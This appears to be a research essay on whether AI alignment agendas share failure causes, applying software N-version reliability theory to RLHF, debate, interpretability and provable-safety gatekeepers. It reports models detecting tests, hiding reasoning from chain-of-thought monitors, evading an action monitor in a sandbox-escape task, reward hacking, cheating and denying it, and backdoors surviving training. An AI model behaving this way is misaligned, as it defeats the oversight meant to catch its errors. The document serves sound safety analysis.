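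Suppose someone picks two programs from this population at random. On any particular input, their failures are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, however, the input also varies. Averaging θ(x)² over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their mean failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Inputs almost always differ in difficulty, so the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

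Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but their results are correlated because the same unknown condition applies to both.

The model of easy and hard alignment works the same way. With a hard-case chance of success of 0.1, an empirical agenda fails with probability 0.3 if alignment is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, so two agendas both fail with probability 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. If the first has failed, the second's probability of failing rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Differences in the research groups' staff, funders and methods do not remove this correlation.

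The effect can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few difficult inputs. In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, almost always on one of two difficult inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time. If one program fails, there is a 64% chance that the other fails too.

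Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much redundancy reduces failures. In one example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A majority vote among five programs makes failure about a hundred times less likely. If the programs failed independently, it would make failure more than 100,000 times less likely. To bring the failure probability below one in a billion, an engineer would need seventeen programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

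In other examples, adding programs eventually makes the system worse, because most programmers would get certain inputs wrong, so a larger group is more likely to outvote the correct answer. Research bets don't have this problem if developers can tell which agenda has succeeded. If they can't, they might deploy a method that has failed, and adding agendas would be worth less than the formula for the value of provable safety implies.

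The software experiments can't supply a value of φ for alignment research, because the programmers all solved one problem from one specification, whereas alignment agendas approach their task in different ways. The experiments do show that a funder can't get independence just by funding separate groups.

Using different methods might do more. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways, as Littlewood and colleagues explain. Each method then has its own measure of difficulty, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

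P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

If inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Rushby later examined the special case in which one of two programs may have no faults. For alignment, the best insurance would be a method that does better in the conditions where the empirical agendas fail. A method with the same chance of success in all conditions has zero covariance with every other method, like the independent 5% bet.

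### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program in different ways. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification, using 23 AI models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempted programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors in a million further tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

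Many of the errors came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could calculate φ for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, giving a φ of 1. Forty pairs had a φ of zero or below, so some combinations were much better than others. Majority votes by groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

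In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, this rose to 72%. Varying the instructions to the models had almost no effect on the overlap in failures, but using different models reduced it.

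The same experiment shows why a funder can't choose bets by correlation alone. Mixed groups of five programs, voting by majority, got 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures were independent, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. But the single-model groups were more reliable, giving fully correct results in 94% of cases against 91% for the mixed groups. The most likely explanation is that the single-model groups had better programs, and mixing models didn't reduce the correlation between failures enough to make up for the difference.

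## How far the empirical agendas fail for the same reasons

Nobody can count the joint failures of alignment agendas the way Knight and Leveson counted those of computer programs. The evidence for premise 2, that the empirical agendas fail under some of the same conditions, comes partly from reasoning about how the methods work and partly from experiments on current models.

### Seven techniques under seven conditions

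Dung and Mai compared RLHF, its AI-rated variant (RLAIF), weak-to-strong generalisation, debate, Scientist AI, representation engineering and iterated amplification. In representation engineering, researchers show a model examples of a concept such as honesty, find the associated pattern of activations, and strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can solve, trains those systems to match the combined result, and repeats the process with the resulting stronger systems.

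Dung and Mai asked whether each technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of these conditions:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine arrangements in which one checks another.
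- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many areas. Betley and colleagues produced this effect by training models to write insecure code.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model that learned to behave well in training behaves dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

Their published 2026 paper contains these verdicts:

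| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
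| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds† | holds† | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear† | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |

† The written analysis treats this condition as a failure mode.

Dung and Mai filled in each cell by judgement, reasoning from published research, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. They judge that RLHF holds against collusion because people supply the feedback. They judge that RLAIF fails under capability jumps because, as far as they know, nobody has shown that it works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model it rates. For debate under capability jumps, they offer the analogy that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format. Other researchers could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

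Dung and Mai's table and text also disagree in places, and the mismatches in the October 2025 preprint remain in the published version. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but according to the text, AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The text is probably more reliable here, because it gives a reason and the discussion section repeats the point about deception. If so, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed analysis agree that bad generalisation is a failure mode, since the technique might train a model to deceive more effectively. The discussion section omits this, which makes the technique look safer than the analysis supports.

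These corrections do not affect the clearest finding, which is that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all fail under five of the seven conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai say the three share these failures because they all fit the standard recipe for language models, in which developers train a network on a huge amount of text and then adjust it with examples and feedback. Fitting this recipe also makes the techniques cheap to use.

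Debate and representation engineering look much more complementary. Debate withstands deception, while representation engineering withstands most of the conditions that defeat debate. Dung and Mai conclude that combining them could prevent almost all the failure modes, if the two are compatible. But this assumes that the conditions arise one at a time. If models were both deceptive and inclined to collude, deception could defeat representation engineering and collusion could defeat debate. The two conditions may well occur together, since a model pretending to be aligned has a reason to cooperate with another doing the same. Debate's advantage against deception is also theoretical, because it rests on theorems about ideal debaters.

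Bad generalisation is the only condition that defeats all six empirical techniques, though it does not defeat Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai treat as a dissimilar approach.

Dung and Mai deliberately picked conditions that might affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, which makes the techniques look more alike than they are. For example, they left out the possibility that falsehoods are as easy to defend as truths, which would mainly hurt debate. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations. They didn't estimate how likely each condition is, or how likely a technique is to fail under it, so nobody can calculate φ from their table. Experiments on current models fill some of these gaps.

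### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, evaluators overestimate its safety and red-teamers find fewer problems. Adversarial training also becomes less effective, because developers can only correct the bad behaviour they find. Researchers also use tests to decide whether a new training method works, so the same weakness could mislead researchers in several agendas at once.

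Current models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs during UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

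The 96% figure doesn't show how far the tests were wrong. Suspicion distorts a test only if it changes what the model does and is more common in tests than in ordinary use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would behave equally well everywhere. But there is some evidence of changed behaviour. UK AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Nobody has measured how much dangerous behaviour the tests miss as a result.

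Interpretability seems less exposed to this problem. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, which gives developers a reason to distrust a good test result. But it can't show how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

AI agents usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers typically have another language model read this reasoning along with the agent's actions and block anything that looks harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that, in almost every setting studied, monitors that read the reasoning were substantially more effective than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. It also found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement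 learning at the scale then in use.

More recent results are less encouraging. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. One of these properties is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

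UK AISI also asked models to get past the limits of a simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. The developers had switched off its safeguards and the researchers had told it to try, so the result measures ability, not inclination. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

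OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. It found that models that predict text better, before any further training, can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect monitoring written reasoning to get harder as models improve. The common cause is general progress in AI, which nobody is likely to halt to keep models easy to monitor.

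If more of a model's reasoning happens inside the network, tools that examine the network may still be able to detect it. Lindsey says Anthropic changed its priorities partly because the decline of written reasoning makes monitors that read a model's activations more urgent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The technique revealed reasoning that never appeared in the output.

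*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported another internal signal, which accompanies reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire built detectors for this signal that can run while a model is working.

Such tools are not yet a substitute for readable reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses them in some of its monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI likewise concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. For now, a decline in readable reasoning would weaken oversight overall, even though it would leave some empirical methods intact.

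### Training that generalises unpredictably

Every training-based method relies on a model generalizing to cases it has not seen, and researchers do not understand well what determines how it generalizes. RLHF might teach a model to be honest in general, or only in situations that resemble its training. Both models would give raters the same answers, so more feedback of the same kind would not necessarily distinguish them.

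Emergent misalignment is a demonstrated case of surprising generalisation. Betley and colleagues took models that had already gone through standard alignment training and gave them a narrow course of further training, which made them misbehave in unrelated areas. Dung and Mai count emergent misalignment and bad generalisation as separate failure modes, but the two modes overlap, so techniques that fail under both are not quite as fragile as counting them separately would imply.

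They expect representation engineering to help against emergent misalignment but to fail against bad generalisation as a whole. Other researchers traced emergent misalignment to internal patterns associated with "evil" characters, which the model had picked up from its original training text. Once researchers know which pattern to look for, they can detect or suppress it. But nobody knows in advance what form bad generalisation will take next, and suppressing a pattern may teach a model to deceive in another way.

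Unintended effects of training are the most serious candidate for a shared cause of failure across the empirical agendas, but also one of the least measured. The insecure-code experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects. They don't show how often ordinary alignment training produces dangerous behaviour in very capable models, or whether every empirical method would miss that behaviour. Lindsey describes recent cases in which Claude and other AI models exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Training had not prevented this behaviour, but people discovered it and could investigate it.

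### Work that is too hard to judge

If a model in RLHF training makes a scientific claim that no rater can check, the raters have to base the reward on whether the claim seems true, although they want to base it on whether the claim is true. Dung and Mai expect debate and weak-to-strong generalisation to have the same problem eventually.

They exempt representation engineering, because it doesn't depend on anyone rating answers, and iterated amplification, because they consider the question irrelevant to it. The second exemption seems generous, since a person who splits up a task still has to know whether the partial answers are good enough to build on.

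Researchers can't measure this problem directly on tasks beyond human ability, so they have studied AI judges, which are used in RLAIF and much automated monitoring. These judges can handle far more work than people can, but their errors resemble those of the systems they judge.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The largest study of this problem is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time,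 compared with about 13% by chance.

Some of this agreement has nothing to do with AI, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people who got a question wrong would probably cluster on them too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. On the smaller leaderboard, one standard deviation of extra accuracy in one model went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Using a judge from a different company therefore gives limited protection, and less as models improve.

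When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, the judge overrated weaker models because it marked their answers as correct wherever it shared their mistakes. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. Training a strong model on such a judge's verdicts would reward some shared errors and penalise some answers that were better than the judge's own.

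Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between two models by how much they agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

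Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models similar to a judge are often more accurate too, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, which reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although their real accuracies on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

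Similarity also limits weak-to-strong generalisation. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its weaker supervisor. They attribute the gains to the two models knowing different things. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase, so RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation could both deteriorate for the same reason. Debate might suffer too, because the judge won't hear about a flaw that both debaters miss.

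A judge that shares a model's blind spot will approve the resulting mistakes. This has the same effect as collusion but requires no deception or coordination.

Adding more AI judges provides less extra evidence when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these ten judges it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the paper's figure. If the average correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one AI system appeared significantly better than another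 only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that their errors were correlated too. This may be because the judges learned the same biases in training, or because they disagreed with human raters on questions where the raters disagreed among themselves.

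These studies all concern mistakes about facts or the quality of a piece of work, and none tests whether AI judges would miss the same dangerous plan. They establish a common cause of failure for methods that use one AI system to rate another, but give no direct reason to think that interpretability would fail in the same cases. Hossain and colleagues also suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share, a partial remedy that works where somebody can still supply such answers.

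### When one method catches what another misses

In several cases, a second empirical method has found a problem that the first missed. This would rarely happen if the empirical agendas all failed together.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known audit. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in RLHF would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective using interpretability tools, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that access to different kinds of information matters.

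In a similar test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could use the researchers' tool for describing activations did better than those that couldn't, and sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. This usefully extends the earlier result, because a flaw that arises by accident may leave no obvious trace in the data.

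Looking inside a model can also expose a misleading test result. Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge through "unlearning", then check that the model answers questions about it less well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons in models after unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

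Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of altered models, some of which had backdoors, with those of the originals, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The backdoor in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment had survived three kinds of training, so interpretability may help where those methods fail together. However, Shone and Dunlap studied different models, and their auditor could compare each one with its original. When a flaw develops during a model's original training, there may be no clean version to compare.

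Monitoring has caught cheating that questioning missed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI had checked its cheating monitor against examples that people identified by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

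In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, who works on monitoring at UK AISI, gave a personal assessment that present oversight is "pretty decent" and that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. *Loss of Oversight*, the institute's report from the same month by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that much of today's oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. The two assessments are compatible, since oversight methods may complement each other now and still weaken together as AI improves.

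A more basic limitation of the audits is that in most of them researchers planted the flaw themselves, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Developers need to know how often a second method catches the flaws that the first one misses. Suppose that testing would catch 80 out of 100 dangerous models and that interpretability, used alone, would catch half. If the two were independent, ten dangerous models would get past both. But the 20 that pass the tests may be unusually hard to detect, and if interpretability catches only a quarter of those, 15 will get through. Researchers have no comparable measurements for models that became dangerous unintentionally.

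### Where the dependence is strongest

The case for shared failure is strongest for RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. All three apply feedback to networks built in the same way, and the measurements of correlated errors support Dung and Mai's reasoning about RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, which use AI supervisors. A funder should treat a portfolio of these three methods as poorly diversified. Behavioural evaluations don't add much independence either if models recognise when they are being evaluated, although the size of that effect is unknown.

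Interpretability is less exposed to these shared causes of failure. Test recognition and unwritten reasoning weaken methods that rely on a model's outputs, which makes it more useful to look inside the model. But interpretability may still depend on the model's cooperation. The component that describes activations in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool starts as a copy of the model under examination, so a sufficiently deceptive model might conceivably produce a misleading interpreter, though nobody has shown this happening. Dangerous generalisation could plausibly defeat interpretability along with all the other methods, but that is also a conjecture.

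In the earlier model of easy and hard alignment, the value of another empirical agenda depended heavily on its chance of success in the hard case. The evidence suggests that this chance differs between agendas. If alignment is hard because models hide their intentions from testers, interpretability could have a much better chance than another variant of RLHF. Funders can therefore get some insurance against the failure of feedback-based training from interpretability, and provable safety has to compete with it for funding.

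## Whether a mathematical guarantee escapes the shared reasons for failure

When interpretability researchers examine a network, they have to judge what their observations mean. A mathematical proof supports its conclusion differently, which is the main reason to believe premise 3, that provable safety does not share most of the conditions that make the empirical agendas fail. The premise is convincing for the proof itself, but much less so for the world model and the safety specification, which people have to write before they can prove anything.

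### Why the checker need not trust the prover

Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it in a minute without having to trust the person who suggested it.

Proof certificates work the same way. Take the earlier example of an AI controller for an electricity grid, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the daily probability of a blackout. Several of the certificates that Dalrymple lists resemble a danger score, which is a function that gives every state of the grid a number V. A simple version has four properties:

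- V is never negative.
- V is at most 0.00001 in every state in which the day can start.
- V is at least 1 in every blackout state, and stays fixed once a blackout has happened.
- Whatever the demand for power, V does not rise on average from one moment to the next.

Let p be the probability of a blackout during the day. The average value of V at the end of the day is at least p, because V ends the day at 1 or more if there was a blackout and is never negative. The average started no higher than 0.00001 and never rose, so p is at most 0.00001.

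An AI system might need weeks of computing time to find such a function for a real grid, using methods that nobody understands. It must then prove that the function has all four properties in every state the world model allows. The checker compares each step of the proof with a fixed list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. A dishonest AI system could waste time or withhold a proof, but it could not get a false theorem past a correct checker.

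A proof removes most of the danger of deception because it covers every input in the world model, including any that would trigger bad behaviour. Testers see only a sample of an AI system's behaviour, so a system can pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test. If any input in the world model would make the system misbehave, the theorem that it is safe is false, and no valid proof of it exists. The backdoor in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment survived three kinds of training, but no one could have proved that system safe using a correct definition of misbehaviour and a world model that included the trigger.

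For a similar reason, bad generalisation need not undermine the guarantee. If the power stations fail in a combination that never came up in the controller's training, the proof still covers it as long as the world model includes that combination. An unfamiliar situation is a threat only if the world model omits it or describes it wrongly.

RLHF and debate become less reliable when judging a piece of work is nearly as hard as doing it. Checking a longer proof takes more time but no more understanding, so proof checking avoids this problem however capable the prover becomes. The checker is a few hundred lines of human-written code with no goals, so collusion isn't a concern either. It also doesn't come from the same training data as the prover, so it doesn't inherit the prover's blind spots the way AI judges seem to.

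### A tested system beside one that may be perfect

Nuclear engineers have had to work out how much such a dissimilar protection system adds to safety. At Sizewell B, a British power station, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and its required failure rate was no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults, though a regulator would not accept this as certain.

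Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine the two kinds of claim. Let f be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let q be the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ f × q.

If the backup is perfect, the reactor always shuts down, so a joint failure requires both a failure of the main system and an imperfect backup. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. The probability of a joint failure is then the probability that the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Once f and q are known, a failure of the main system on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that the backup is perfect,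 because perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

Ordinary redundancy doesn't allow this multiplication, because fallible programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands. A claim of perfection avoids that problem. If f is 1 in 1,000 and q, the chance of a flaw in the backup, is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000, even though a 1% chance of a flaw is a modest claim.

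The independence holds only if f and q are known, and in practice nobody knows them. An assessor's beliefs about the two may be correlated. Suppose the main system fails in testing in a way that suggests its engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs. The backup's engineers may have made the same mistake, so the assessor should have less confidence in both systems.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the requirements, in which case f is 0.001 and q is 0.01. There is a 10% chance that they didn't, in which case f is 0.1 and q is 0.5. The average of f is 0.0109 and the average of q is 0.059, and multiplying these averages gives about 0.0006. The correct bound is the average of the products, 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005. Multiplying the averages would therefore understate the bound by a factor of nearly eight.

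Littlewood and Rushby handle this by giving shared faults a term of their own. If C is the probability of a fault that would defeat both systems, and f and q are now the assessor's average estimates in the absence of such a fault, the bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × f × q.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the earlier values of f and q, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems until f and q were each 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from C.

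Shared faults of this kind do happen. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge, but the one that did could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but another computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the pump failure and the missing alarm to the same mistake in the requirements about what made a fuel computer healthy.

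Developers could treat an empirically aligned AI system as the main system and a formally verified gatekeeper as the backup, but two things weaken the comparison. A claim of perfection was plausible for the Sizewell backup partly because it was so simple, whereas the case for a gatekeeper on a complex AI system would have to rest much more on its proof. A proof also falls short of perfection because, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, the specification may be wrong. Many proposed guarantees for AI are weaker still and only bound the probability of a violation. *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the theory to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which is closer to that case. No extension removes C, though, and for AI nobody has grounds for a figure like 1 in 100,000.

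### Where the faults in verified software lay

Software with machine-checked proofs has been in use long enough for researchers to look for its faults. Some of the best evidence concerns compilers, the programs that translate code written by people into instructions for a computer. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid programs in the language C (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault.

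In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a simple comparison so that the computer treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, also had bugs. Csmith, a random testing tool, found some that made it produce wrong code without warning, but they were in parts the proof did not cover. The middle end of a compiler reworks a program to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert after about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019). Random testing can't show that CompCert's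 middle end had no bugs, but the same kind of testing did find them in the other compilers.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go astray. The protocols, or rules, for doing this are notoriously hard to implement correctly. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no faults in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems had many.

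They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Verdi's developers, for example, had assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, so a server that received only part of one could crash. Chapar's developers had assumed a reliable network but used a method of sending messages that can lose or duplicate them. Two more were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof could not rule out a duplicated message taking effect twice.

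The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make the tools accept incorrect programs. This is a reason to keep the trusted checker small. IronFleet's tools included a compiler, a verifier and an automated solver, which together contain far more code than a checker of a few hundred lines.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are good evidence about where to look for bugs in verified systems, but too few to estimate how often such systems fail. The faulty parts amounted to only a few hundred lines of code in each system, and most of the bugs were of a kind that testing can find. The researchers' testing toolkit detected 13 of the 16, though it would probably do less well on new bugs, since they designed it with these in mind.

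For software, then, proofs and tests seem to miss different faults. The proofs had removed protocol faults that developers of unverified systems often overlook, and testing could find most of the false assumptions behind the proofs. This supports premise 3 more directly than anything yet known about AI. But the developers of these systems had a great advantage, because a fairly short formal statement can describe what it means to store data consistently, while no such statement exists for avoiding harm.

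### Where AI enters the gatekeeper design

In Dalrymple's 2024 design, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, would do most of the writing of the world model, the specification and the proof. They would help build a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only within limits that the gatekeeper can prove safe.

| Step | What frontier models do | What catches their mistakes |
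|---|---|---|
| World model | Draft it from documents, data and conversations with experts | Human audit |
| Specification | Draft formal criteria for safety and for success | Human audit and public deliberation |
| Controller | Supply the network that further training turns into a controller | The proof |
| Proof | Search for a certificate | A formally verified checker |
| Operation | Run the controller | Monitoring against the world model, and a backup controller |

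The proof makes errors in the controller harmless, and the checker does the same for errors in the proof, but no program can do this for errors in the world model or the specification. If the world model gives a power line twice its real capacity, the line can still overload even if every later step is flawless.

The assumptions in a draft could also contradict one another. Ordinary logic would then allow a proof of any claim, including that the controller is safe, and the checker would accept the proof because every step follows the rules. Auditors can guard against this by confirming that the draft allows events that have happened, such as last winter's worst storm. Subtler errors are harder to find, and a deceptive AI that intended to cause harm in a particular way would only have to leave that possibility out of its draft.

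Because of this danger, Dalrymple required a modelling language that people can understand and teams of people to audit the results. But those teams would have a lot to audit. AI models would extract measurements from spreadsheets and charts, take equations from scientific papers, and sometimes propose equations from data alone. They would also discuss parts of the world model with human reviewers or possibly with each other. If AI reviewers make the same mistakes as often as Kim and colleagues found, their agreement would add little assurance.

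Like a judge in an AI debate, the human auditors would have to assess work by systems that may know more than they do. Ammann's 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis acknowledges that, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". It lists scalable oversight, which is also the aim of one of the empirical agendas, among the capabilities the programme wants to develop, so that a small team can follow the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

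The programme assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal methods without anyone having to trust them blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can contribute "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

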